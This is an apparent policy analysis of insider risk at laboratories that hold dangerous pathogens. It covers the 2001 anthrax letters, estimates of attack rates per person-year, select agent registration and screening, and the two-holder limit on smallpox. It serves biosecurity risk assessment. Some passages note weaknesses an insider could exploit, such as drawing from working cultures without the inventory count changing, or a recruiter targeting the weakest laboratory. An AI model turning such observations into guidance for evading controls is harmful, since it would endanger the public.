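Ghaffarzadegan's 2007 paper *How a System Backfires* used a computer simulation to test the logic of Sagan's argument, also without field data. It modelled officials who hire more guards whenever security seems too low. With infiltration through the guard force, security rose at first but fell before it reached the target. Shirking alone wasted effort without reducing security, though it made the damage from infiltration worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire either, but it led officials to take on more risky facilities until infiltration could do serious harm. The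 simulation gave some support to the arguments about common-mode failure and shirking, and less to the one about overcompensation.

The result on infiltration depends heavily on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that managers' capacity to supervise stayed fixed at ten guards. The chance that any one guard was an infiltrator was 0.05% in a force of ten and 1% in a force of twelve, so two extra guards raised the expected number of infiltrators 24-fold, from 0.005 to 0.12. When supervision grew along with the force, security reached its target and stayed close to it. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning about too little supervision than as evidence against hiring.

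The finding on shirking also depends on Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model in which each person chooses how hard to work, relying on colleagues can make a larger team less reliable than a smaller one. However, Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the same journal exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan takes this as a criticism of Sagan.

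Bunn thought the problem arose wherever somebody decides how many people to assign to a security or safety task. Extending it to whole institutions is a further inference, and only part of the reasoning about guards carries over. Extra guards bring some protection to weigh against the danger, because a second guard can stop an attack that the first one misses, but an eleventh laboratory does nothing to prevent a theft at the other ten. Keeping a pathogen out of the wrong hands requires every holder to succeed, so it is safest with one holder, just as an aircraft that any engine failure would destroy is safest with one engine. A government may still want eleven laboratories for their research.

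Bunn's points about larger forces apply within an institution. A laboratory with forty staff can require two people to be present whenever anybody opens the freezer, but a new laboratory with five staff may find this impractical. This is a reason to prefer a few large holders to many small ones with the same total staff. Bunn's point about hurried hiring also applies directly. GAO found that American laboratories were growing in number and hiring many new workers, with no national standards for training them and no duty to report their qualifications.

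Shirking can occur between institutions as well as inside them. Before the Fort Hood shooting, FBI-led counterterrorism teams in San Diego and Washington each believed the other was monitoring Hasan's emails to a radical cleric, and neither was. Similarly, a laboratory that hires a scientist from another holder may assume that the previous employer vetted the scientist carefully.

### Recruiters look for the weakest institution

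An intelligence service or terrorist group that wants an insider chooses one deliberately. Bunn observes that security systems have to withstand intelligent people, who may think of an attack that the designers did not. The simplified case, in which a service makes one approach a year and chooses the weakest laboratory, can be extended to recruiters with more resources or less information. This argument is a deduction from how a sensible recruiter would behave, not a finding from recorded cases.

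Suppose a recruiter's approach to someone at any of ten existing laboratories has a 5% chance of success. The table shows the recruiter's chance of at least one success in a year, before and after an eleventh laboratory joins. In one version, the new laboratory is better guarded than the others and an approach there has a 2% chance of success; in the other, it is worse guarded and the chance is 20%.

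| What the recruiter does | Ten laboratories | With a stronger newcomer | With a weaker newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches the weakest laboratory | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Approaches the three weakest | 14.3% | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Approaches every laboratory | 40.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Approaches one at random | 5.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% |

Adding a laboratory with weaker security raises the risk in every row. The increase is largest when the recruiter can make only one approach, because the new laboratory replaces a much harder target. Adding a laboratory with stronger security raises the risk a little if the recruiter can approach every laboratory. If the recruiter cannot tell which laboratories are weak, it slightly lowers the risk by drawing some approaches away from easier targets. That benefit is hard to rely on, since a competent recruiter would try to find out where security was poor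 before approaching anyone.

Self-motivated insiders do not compare laboratories in this way, so a new laboratory's staff add their own risk even when the laboratory does not increase the risk of recruitment. A well-run new laboratory therefore adds a little to the total risk, and being no weaker than the others is a sensible condition for admitting it.

The difference also affects where extra security does the most good. Halving the chance of self-motivated misuse at any one of the ten laboratories reduces the overall risk by the same amount, provided they have the same number of staff and the same risk per person. But if a recruiter can find the weakest laboratory, money spent on security elsewhere achieves nothing until that laboratory is as secure as the next weakest. Regulators may not know which laboratory is weakest. GAO noted in 2009 that high-containment laboratories without select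 agents fell outside federal oversight, although terrorists or thieves could target them too.

### More possible sources of a leak

An insider who expects investigators to identify them has a reason not to act. When only one laboratory has a particular strain, investigators can trace a stolen sample to it. If ten laboratories have the strain, each with forty people, investigators begin with 400 possible sources. Adding an eleventh laboratory makes little difference, but a total of 230 would bring the number of people to 9,200. The FBI eventually traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to one laboratory, and the investigation still took years.

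Intelligence officials told GAO that if another attack like the one in 2001 occurred, they would need to know the number and location of high-containment laboratories that did not work with select agents, because somebody could have used one of them to prepare the material. None of the twelve federal agencies that GAO surveyed knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify the regulator and obtain consent or a licence before starting work with human, animal or genetically modified pathogens.

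If a lower chance of being caught makes people more willing to steal, each new institution that holds the knowledge slightly raises the risk at all the others by adding suspects, just as less thorough inspection would raise it. Managers may also take less care when investigators are less likely to trace a leak to their institution. The strength of both effects is unknown, but the first should be weakest for people who don't expect to be punished. Someone who plans to die in an attack, or whom a foreign government has promised to shelter, has little reason to care how many other suspects there are. Deterrence matters more for an employee who wants money or revenge and hopes to keep their job afterwards.

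## How often insiders have misused dangerous pathogens

The annual risks in the earlier examples, such as 0.1% for each laboratory, were illustrations. To estimate the real risk, we need to count past cases of misuse and the people who could have committed them, and both counts are uncertain. The best-known American case is the anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators blamed a scientist at an Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

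### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes containing anthrax bacteria to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others became ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Another 31 tested positive for exposure, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. The letters contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and one sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005. The Environmental Protection Agency spent $27 million cleaning up Capitol Hill alone.

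In the early years, investigators could not tell whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person was responsible. They looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. One was Steven Hatfill, who had worked from 1997 to 1999 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The public learned in August 2002 that the FBI was interested in him. By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of anthrax at the institute, and they cleared Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms that held it.

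On 6 August 2008 the FBI alleged that the "sole culprit" was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the institute for 28 years and was in charge of the flask. Ivins had died by suicide on 29 July, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone, but no court tested the evidence. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, Ivins's lawyer, Paul Kemp, said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything". Rush Holt, a congressman from the part of New Jersey where the letters were posted, doubted that the FBI's evidence would have stood up in court.

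The genetic evidence was also weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed in its summary, which called the link between the letters and the flask conclusive. In February 2011 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The case against Ivins also rested on other evidence, such as late nights in the laboratory around the time of each mailing that he could not adequately explain to investigators.

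Whether or not Ivins was guilty, his employer missed or discounted several warnings. According to an FBI search warrant application cited by GAO, he had told a co-worker of "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts at times" and was afraid of losing control of himself. After the attacks, he twice tested areas outside his laboratory for anthrax without permission. The first time, he also cleaned a colleague's desk and computer and told none of his superiors. An Army investigation described this conduct in detail, but his name did not come up as a suspect. At the time, he was helping the FBI as a technical adviser, and the institute had assigned him to analyse the anthrax from the letters. In March 2003, he and two colleagues received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian employees.

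Ivins kept his security clearance during the investigation, and he passed a lie-detector test that included questions about the attacks. In November 2007 he lost access to the high-containment laboratories. That same month, the institute certified him under its personnel reliability programme, which was meant to confirm that people with access to dangerous pathogens could be trusted with them. He lost access to the remaining laboratories in March 2008, but on 10 July he still attended a briefing on a new plague vaccine.

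In July 2009 a federal judge authorised the study of Ivins's mental health that became the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel's *The Amerithrax Case*. According to Emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a blog post that draws on a newspaper account, the panel apparently thought that facts about his past should have disqualified him from holding a clearance. The post is hostile to the study, partly because the psychiatrist who suggested it had also consulted on the investigation. Hindsight is also a problem, because a panel that starts from the view that Ivins was the attacker will see more in his history than a manager who knew him as a respected vaccine researcher.

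### More people with access

The attack led the government to spend about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research, much of which needed high-containment laboratories. For most of the previous fifty years, only two American institutions had BSL-4 laboratories. By June 2009 seven such laboratories were operating, and GAO expected 13 once those planned or under construction opened. The number of BSL-3 laboratories in the state public health system rose from 69 in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

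If the FBI was right about Ivins, the government responded to a threat from inside a laboratory by giving more people the same kind of access. But the officials who approved the first new laboratories did not know the source of the threat, because the investigation did not focus on Ivins until 2007.

The number of people with CDC approval grew by about a quarter between 2004 and 2008, and more than 60% of that increase came in 2005. No comparable count exists from before the attack, because institutions did not have to be fully registered until November 2003. The growth in laboratories makes it very likely that the number of insiders grew after 2001, but nobody can say by how much.

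At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, had 8,902 approved people at 230 institutions. The number of approved people seems to have fallen 14% since 2008, but the two counts are not directly comparable.

| Date | People approved | Who the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | 8,335 | CDC approvals only |
| End of 2008 | 10,365 | CDC approvals only |
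| Early 2009 | 14,514 | CDC's 10,365 plus 4,149 approved by the Department of Agriculture, possibly with some people counted twice |
| End of 2024 | 8,902 | Both agencies, with each person counted once |

The fall is closer to 39% when measured from the combined count for early 2009, though the real fall is smaller if that count included some people more than once. This can happen because some researchers have access at several institutions. In 2024, the 8,902 people with access held 9,225 approvals.

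The number of institutions with BSL-3 laboratories registered with either agency also fell, from 279 in 2008 to 181 in 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions of all kinds left the programme. An institution must destroy or transfer its select agents before it leaves, but its staff keep their skills.

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) released the 2024 figures in September 2025. A newer publication (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026) covers 2025 but deals with how promptly inspectors issued their reports, not how many people had access.

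### Turning one case into a rate

GAO made the only rough comparison between the number of cases and the number of people who could have misused pathogens. It wrote that Ivins, assuming he was the attacker, was "one rogue insider in a period of some 60 years", while several thousand other laboratory staff could have done the same and did not. It called the historical probability of a repeat very small but did not calculate it.

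Calculating the rate of attacks requires the number of person-years, where one person-year means one person having access for one year. GAO's wording allows at least two readings. If about 5,000 people had access at any given time, 60 years comes to 300,000 person-years, and one attack is a rate of 3.3 per million person-years. If about 5,000 people had access in total over the 60 years, each for ten years on average, there were only 50,000 person-years, and the rate is 20 per million.

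Both figures have a wide margin of error because they rest on a single case. For one attack in 300,000 person-years, the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 19 attacks per million person-years. This is the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with what happened. A rate at the bottom of the range would have given only a 2.5% chance of any attack, and a rate at the top only a 2.5% chance of one or none.

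The select agent programme provides a second estimate. Assuming an average of about 9,500 approved people from the end of 2003 to the end of 2024, the total is roughly 200,000 person-years. That average is a cautious guess, since the combined count was well above it in 2009. The programme reports that work in its registered laboratories has caused no illness or death among the general public since 2003. This mainly covers accidents, but an insider attack with many victims would probably also have become public.

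If there were no insider attacks in those 200,000 person-years, an upper limit on the rate is more useful than the best estimate of zero, which is implausible. At a rate of 15 attacks per million person-years, the expected number over the period would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 15 per million.

| Basis of the estimate | Attacks | Person-years | Attacks per million person-years | Annual risk from a new holder with 40 people |
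|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people at any time for 60 years | 1 | 300,000 | 3.3 (0.08 to 19) | 0.013% |
| 5,000 people in total, with access for ten years each | 1 | 50,000 | 20 (0.5 to 111) | 0.08% |
| Select agent programme since 2003 | 0, by assumption | 200,000 | Below about 15 | Below about 0.06% |

An annual risk of 0.06% for a new laboratory with forty people means about one attack every 1,700 years, and 0.013% means about one every 7,500 years. Both risks are lower than the 0.1% in the earlier illustrations. At the lower rate of 3.3 per million, the chance of an attack by any of the programme's 8,902 people is 2.9% a year, or about one attack every 34 years. At the upper limit, it is 12.5% a year.

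The high estimate of 20 per million fits poorly with the absence of attacks since 2003. At that rate, there should have been about four attacks, and the chance of none would have been under 2%. So either the rate was never that high, or it has fallen. At 3.3 per million, the chance of no attacks over the whole period was 51% even if nothing had improved. The absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence that the security measures introduced after 2001 have worked.

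Ivins's guilt is disputed, but the count is still one insider if another person with authorised access took the anthrax. If the attacker was an outsider, the count falls to zero, and the upper limit from 300,000 person-years would be about 10 per million.

People also began asking about the rate because an attack had happened, which tends to make the estimate too high. Similarly, a town that investigates its cancer rate after an unusual cluster of cases will probably find a high one. Including laboratories in other countries would reduce this bias by adding many person-years, but incidents there may be less well known.

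### Thefts and other biological crimes

These estimates cover only attacks. Insider misuse also includes stealing a culture without ever using it and passing a dangerous method to an outsider. The total rate of misuse is therefore at least as high as the rate of attacks, and it could be much higher.

US law requires laboratories to report every theft, loss or release of a select agent. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) explains that the government must also tell Congress each year how many reports it received and what they concerned. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. A year with no thefts among 8,902 people is reassuring, but it is compatible with a rate of up to about 340 thefts per million person-years, or a 1.3% chance of a theft each year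 at a laboratory with forty staff.

The programme counts an incident as a theft if somebody took the material without authority, and as a loss if the laboratory cannot account for it. It reported all nine losses to the FBI. One laboratory later recovered its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as staff using or destroying material without updating the inventory. These explanations are plausible, but an undetected theft could also appear in the records as a loss, or not appear at all.

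The programme notified the FBI of five other matters that year. Two involved select agents that were found outside registered rooms or were missing from the inventory. The third involved a trespasser who did not get into a registered area, and the fourth was a suspicious email. The fifth concerned a former employee whom the programme described only as "associated with a loss". That is the closest to an insider case in the 2024 figures, and it may have been innocent.

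Lists of biological crimes cover a longer period. For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998), Carus searched public sources for every case in which somebody had used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent. The 2001 revision covers more than 270 alleged cases from the twentieth century, so it excludes the anthrax letters of 2001. Carus could confirm 27 of the 54 alleged terrorist cases and 56 of the 82 criminal cases. In another 113, he could not clearly classify the perpetrators as terrorists or criminals. He confirmed 97 of these, but almost all the confirmed cases with no identified perpetrator were anthrax hoaxes.

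These totals cannot give a rate of insider misuse, because Carus grouped the cases by motive and his main categories do not separate people with authorised access from everyone else. Dividing the totals by the number of laboratory staff would be wrong, since most people who send hoax letters have never worked in a laboratory.

Carus found many people who had wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the ability to do so. This suggests that the difficulty of the work has prevented more attacks than a lack of bad intentions has. Some staff at laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens already have much of the skill those people lacked, so a rate of misuse based on the general public would be a poor guide to insiders.

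Carus also found that perpetrators had often used agents of little or no military value. A count restricted to select agents would miss such cases. For example, *Biological warfare, bioterrorism, and biocrime* cites a 1997 article by Kolavic and colleagues on an outbreak of dysentery among laboratory workers. Somebody had deliberately contaminated their food, and the bacteria matched the laboratory's own stock. If the culprit worked there, this was insider misuse. But the species, *Shigella dysenteriae*, is not a select agent, so the programme's statistics would not have included the case even if the programme had existed then in its present form.

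### Cases that nobody noticed

Whoever sent the anthrax letters disclosed the attack by including a note with the word "anthrax" in some of them. Carus observed, however, that nearly all bioterrorists had tried to keep their use of biological agents secret, often because the plan depended on people believing that the outbreak was natural. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious group contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and the first official account of the case did not appear until 1997.

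Secret attacks would raise the upper limit for the period since 2003. If d is the share of insider attacks that investigators recognise as such, the limit becomes:

upper limit = 3 ÷ (200,000 × d)

The limit is 15 per million if investigators recognise every attack, 30 if they recognise half, and 150 if they recognise one in ten. At 150 per million, a new holder with forty people would have an annual risk of up to 0.6% instead of 0.06%. One in ten seems too pessimistic for attacks that kill people, because an outbreak of a rare disease attracts attention. It may be too optimistic for thefts, especially of information that somebody has copied or remembered.

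Reporting rules do not solve this problem, as an accident at Texas A&M University showed. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, while cleaning equipment after an experiment. Federal inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later but found nothing, since nobody yet knew she was infected. Tests confirmed the disease in April. The university was legally required to tell the CDC but did so only about a year later, after a watchdog group came across the case by chance. The worker had cooperated and informed the university, which an insider who had stolen something would have every reason not to do.

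### Which people to count

The choice of population can change the estimates as much as missing cases can. The 8,902 people with approval do not include everyone who handles select agents. For example, hospital and diagnostic laboratories sometimes find a select agent in a patient's sample without being registered to keep it. They must then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. In 2024, unregistered laboratories sent the programme about 360 of its 1,484 reports of such identifications.

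Some unregistered facilities have held select agents without realising it. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a federal notice refers to at least 100 discoveries since 2003 of select agents at facilities that were not registered to have them. Official counts of person-years of access leave out the staff at those facilities, and any thefts there before the discoveries probably went unrecorded.

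The official counts include people who pose little danger by themselves. In 2024, only 119 of the 230 institutions were registered for Tier 1, the category of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. The approved staff also vary widely in skill. If only one in ten could carry out an attack, then people who could account for 20,000 of the 200,000 person-years since 2003, and the upper limit on their rate of misuse is 150 per million person-years.

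This makes no difference for a new institution with the usual mix of staff. If four of its forty people had the necessary skill, the combined annual risk would still be at most 0.06%, but if all forty were specialists, the limit would be 0.6%. Headcount is a fair guide to risk only when a new institution has a similar mix of staff to those already in the programme.

### When one attack could be a catastrophe

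Whether one attack in 7,500 years is a negligible risk for a single laboratory depends on how many people an attack would kill. If each attack killed five people, as the anthrax letters did, a laboratory with forty staff and the lower rate of 3.3 per million would cause an average of one death every 1,500 years. Almost any useful research would justify that risk.

But anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another. Suppose the laboratory instead held a virus that spreads between people, and that a deliberate release would kill a million people. The same annual risk of 0.013% would then mean an average of about 133 deaths a year from one laboratory. If only one attack in a hundred set off an epidemic of that size, the average would still be 1.3 deaths a year. Both the million deaths and the one-in-a-hundred chance are invented, but they show why a rate that is acceptable for one pathogen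 may not be for another.

Carus criticised both analysts who treated a mass-casualty attack as only a matter of time and those who dismissed the danger because no such attack had happened yet. He considered bioterrorism a "low probability, potentially high consequence event". A few decades without a disaster offer limited reassurance about such events, because the worst outcomes may account for most of the expected harm even if they are too rare to have occurred in that time.

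In these examples, deaths per attack vary by a factor of 200,000, while the 95% interval around the lower rate spans a factor of about 220. A better estimate of the rate would help, but a government deciding whether one more laboratory should receive a sample would learn more by asking which pathogen the sample contains and how far that pathogen could spread.

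## What biosecurity controls do to the risk each institution adds

The expected harm from insider misuse depends on how many institutions hold a pathogen, how many people at each have access, how likely each person is to misuse it, and how much damage a misuse does. If the institutions are roughly alike, these multiply:

expected harm per year = N × m × q × D

Here N is the number of holders, m is the number of people with access at each, q is each person's annual chance of committing a misuse, and D is the average damage per misuse. Halving any of the four halves the expected harm. The US rules for select agents set no fixed limit on N or m. They focus mainly on lowering q, which is probably the hardest to measure.

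### Registration and inspection

The rules grew out of a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials from a culture collection. No law prevented him from owning them. The collection required only that he run an established laboratory, so he faxed false details on forged letterhead and gave his home address. Staff became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

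Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the committee that designed the government's response. The first rules took effect in 1997 and covered only laboratories that sent or received listed agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register. CDC's list was therefore probably incomplete when the FBI asked in 2001 who held the strain used in the anthrax letters. A 2002 law required laboratories that possessed listed agents to register as well.

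A laboratory that applies today must list the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors then visit, and the laboratory can acquire the agents only after it receives a certificate. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program considered 15 applications from new institutions, most of them left over from earlier years. It approved seven, including one from 2019. Applicants withdrew two, and six were still waiting at the end of the year. Registration therefore seems to slow the growth of N more than it limits N, although the work involved may deter some laboratories from ever applying.

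Registration keeps out people like Harris, who have no real laboratory. The programme must also authorise each pathogen transfer in advance, so an insider can't openly post a culture to a friend at an unregistered laboratory, but could still smuggle out a small vial in a pocket.

Inspections can lower q by forcing careless institutions to improve. This should matter most for recruited insiders, because a recruiter looks for the weakest laboratory and a minimum standard makes it harder to exploit. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced, and suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one institution for possible penalties over its inventory and records. These results could mean that laboratories comply well or that inspectors miss problems. GAO noted in 2009 that parts of the system depended on institutions monitoring themselves and reporting their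 own incidents.

More recent figures provide little evidence of the effect on risk. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. The government changed the list of select agents on 16 January 2025. Removing an agent from the list can reduce the number of registered institutions even if no laboratory gives up a pathogen, so a drop in registrations would not by itself show that the risk had fallen.

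### The security risk assessment

Everyone who needs access must also pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI compares their details and fingerprints with government records. The law bars anyone under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and anyone who has been dishonourably discharged from the armed forces or committed to a mental institution. Citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism cannot have access unless they are permanent US residents. Since 2002 the government has also been able to refuse people whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

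In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people.

| Reason for barring | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States illegally | 7 |
| Convicted of a serious crime | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| Under indictment for a serious crime | 1 |
| Formal finding of mental incapacity | 1 |

Nobody was on the list for suspected terrorism or work for a foreign power. Four people appealed, and all lost. The number of people barred was typical, since the programme had barred between 10 and 30 people each year from 2015 to 2023.

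The 18 people were about 0.4% of those the programme decided on. Barring them reduces q only to the extent that they were more dangerous than the people it approved. Barring them removed about 4% of the risk if each was ten times as likely as an approved person to misuse access, and about 30% if each was a hundred times as likely. An immigration violation seems a poor reason to expect a hundredfold difference.

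The check may prevent more misuse than these figures suggest, because people who know they would fail are unlikely to apply. Institutions also do their own screening before they send names to the FBI. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) gives earlier figures of 192 rejections in 31,349 applications, with 22 of the rejections later overturned on appeal. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, took the low rejection rate as evidence that institutions were already screening people extremely well. But the Council pointed out that it could equally mean that the check was too lenient. Nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied, so the rejection rate could not show which explanation was right.

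A records check can find only what has been recorded, such as a conviction. It cannot reveal a grudge against a supervisor or an arrangement with a foreign intelligence service. In 2009 it did not cover debts or credit history, which federal security clearances routinely did. It also did not exclude people who had voluntarily sought mental health treatment. That is sensible, because excluding them would discourage others from seeking help, but it means that the paranoid thoughts Bruce Ivins described to a co-worker would not have disqualified him. An approval lasts three years, during which a person's finances, beliefs or loyalties can change.

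### Why it is hard to screen for rare people

A better test would still face the base-rate problem: when very few people are dangerous, most of those who fail even an accurate test are harmless. Suppose 1 applicant in 10,000 would misuse access. A test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of the dangerous applicants, and 95% specificity, meaning that it clears 95% of the harmless ones. On average, 10,000 applicants would produce these results:

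| | Would misuse access | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 0.9 | 500 | 501 |
| Pass the test | 0.1 | 9,499 | 9,499 |
| All applicants | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |

Someone who fails the test has less than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. At a laboratory with forty staff, the test would reject two harmless people on average, and about 280 such laboratories would have to use it to catch one dangerous person.

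The assumption that 1 in 10,000 applicants is dangerous is consistent with the record of attacks. Over a ten-year career, a rate of 3.3 attacks per million person-years works out at 1 person in 30,000, and the upper limit of 15 per million at about 1 in 6,700. Counting theft and disclosure as well as attacks would raise the share of dangerous applicants by an unknown amount.

The National Research Council gives a similar example for lie detectors. Suppose a government uses a fairly accurate machine to test 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, but if they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight spies pass. The Council concluded that screening for something this rare requires extremely high accuracy and that no existing test was accurate enough.

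The test in the table would still be useful if it worked that well. Only 1 in 95,000 of the people who pass would be dangerous, so rejecting everyone who fails would cut q by almost 90%. An employer with thousands of equally good applicants might accept losing 5% of them. Select agent laboratories often cannot, because only a few people in the country may have the right training for a senior post. They could instead investigate everyone who fails, but then the result would depend on whether investigators can tell one dangerous person from 500 harmless ones.

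Screening can even make an institution less safe. The Council warned that managers who trust a test may drop other precautions, such as video surveillance. It also noted a concern that intrusive screening could make the people who pass resentful, although it found no clear evidence that this changes how they behave.

### Stricter rules for the most dangerous agents

Until 2012, the same security rules applied to every select agent. An executive order in July 2010 required the government to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, and a federal panel chose 13 as Tier 1, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The 2012 rules added requirements for institutions that hold Tier 1 agents.

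| Tier 1 requirement | Main effect on insider risk |
|---|---|
| Suitability check before access and continuing assessment afterwards | Lowers q if assessors can recognise dangerous people |
| Yearly briefing on recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour | Lowers q if colleagues act on what they see |
| Access outside working hours only with specific approval | Lowers q by reducing the chances to work unobserved |
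| Three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm | Small, because insiders can pass the barriers |
| Searches of visitors and their vehicles on entry and exit | Makes it harder for an insider to use a visitor as a courier |
| Plans for alerting police to suspicious activity | May lower D if police act before anyone uses the material |

The suitability check is the main added control against insider misuse. Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, explain that institutions must screen people before giving them access and then keep monitoring them, partly through self-reports and reports from colleagues. Unlike the FBI check, this monitoring can pick up a change in someone's behaviour the week it happens. But each institution runs its own programme, so the quality can vary, and someone recruiting an insider may be able to find an institution with a weak one.

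Monitoring also depends on colleagues being willing to report concerns. Nidal Hasan's colleagues knew about his views for years without stopping his transfer, and a yearly briefing may not overcome people's reluctance to report a friend. The federal government runs confidential reporting systems for concerns about select agents, but they have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. That may be because problems are rare or because people seldom report them.

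The three barriers are usually fences and locks. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (Jonsson, Cole and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical arrangement with a fenced perimeter, locked building and laboratory doors, and locked freezers. Each barrier delays a burglar, but an approved scientist opens them all with a key card. The card readers do record who entered and when, which may deter someone who expects an investigation.

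Inventories have a similar weakness. Laboratories must keep an accurate count of samples in long-term storage, and the official responsible for the programme checks it every quarter, according to Jonsson and colleagues. Cultures in current use don't need such detailed records. An insider who takes a little from a working culture leaves every stored vial in place, so the count will still match the records.

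None of the Tier 1 requirements that Morse lists makes people work in pairs. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* records that NSABB found a general lack of support for a two-person rule when it consulted scientists and security specialists in 2009. Such a rule would have a considerable advantage over screening because it would not depend on identifying the dangerous person in advance. But it roughly doubles the staff time for each task, and it can raise m if a laboratory has to approve more people to form pairs.

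These rules do little to reduce D once a contagious pathogen is loose. Prompt reporting may help police recover a stolen vial, but vaccines, drugs and hospitals determine how far an outbreak spreads.

### The dispute over reliability programmes

The Tier 1 suitability checks are a limited form of personnel reliability programme. Such programmes combine initial vetting with continuing checks on the conduct and health of people with access. They were first used in nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. A full version may include psychological evaluation, lie-detector tests, drug screening, credit checks and a security clearance.

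After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, the government asked NSABB whether every select agent laboratory should have a personnel reliability programme. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) recommended against a formal national programme. The board found very little evidence that many of the extra assessments could identify people who posed an insider threat. It also feared that the assessments would drive talented researchers into other fields and push select agent work to countries with weaker rules. It warned that isolating select agent researchers from other scientists might even increase the insider threat. Instead, the board recommended improving the FBI check, encouraging a sense of responsibility within laboratories, and shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk.

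GAO reported four months later that nobody had evaluated the cost, effectiveness or impact of the reliability programmes set up since 2001. This is compatible with NSABB's finding but does not by itself support its conclusion, because programmes that haven't been evaluated might work well, badly or not at all. NSABB's prediction that a national programme could do more harm than insiders was also a judgement based on little data.

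By then the military already had programmes of this kind. The Army requires its laboratories to run a reliability programme for people with access to select agents, and the Defense Department's version monitors changes in health, mental state, and drug and alcohol use. The best-known test of such a programme ended in failure when the institute at Fort Detrick certified Ivins in the same month that he lost access to its high-containment laboratories. That case shows that a programme can pass somebody whom investigators already suspect, though a single failure cannot show how often programmes work.

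Counting attacks is unlikely to settle the dispute. If a programme halved the lower estimated rate of one attack every 34 years, the chance of going thirty years without an attack would rise only from 41% to 64%. Either thirty years without an attack or a single attack in that time would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the programme had worked. Evaluators would learn more from frequent events, for example by tracking how many warnings colleagues report and how quickly managers respond.

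The government eventually compromised by adopting NSABB's advice to divide the list by risk and requiring suitability checks for Tier 1, without imposing a full reliability programme on every laboratory. The checks therefore apply where D is largest. Even if a check lowers q by the same amount everywhere, it prevents far more harm at a laboratory with a contagious human virus than at one with a plant disease.

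Later reviews have focused more on whether agencies carried out reforms than on whether the reforms reduced misuse. After several laboratory incidents in 2014, two federal committees recommended 33 actions on safety and security. Haines and Gronvall found that the government had not addressed six of them and had insufficiently addressed eleven others. One missing measure was a system for reporting incidents voluntarily without fear of punishment, like the one American aviation uses. Such a system could also help against insider misuse, because staff may be more willing to report a missing sample or an unlocked freezer if they don't expect to be fired for it.

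### Limiting the number of holders

The control on N is much stricter for smallpox virus. The disease no longer exists in nature, and a resolution of the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, designates only two places to keep the virus: CDC in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Koltsovo.

Limiting the number of holders to two reduces risk without anyone having to predict who is dangerous. A third laboratory cannot join by meeting a security standard, so its staff never become insiders. If each holder has a 0.1% annual chance of misuse and the risks are independent, the combined annual risk is 0.2% for two holders and 20.6% for 230. Screening alone would have to remove about 99% of the risk at each of the 230 laboratories to bring their combined risk down to 0.2%.

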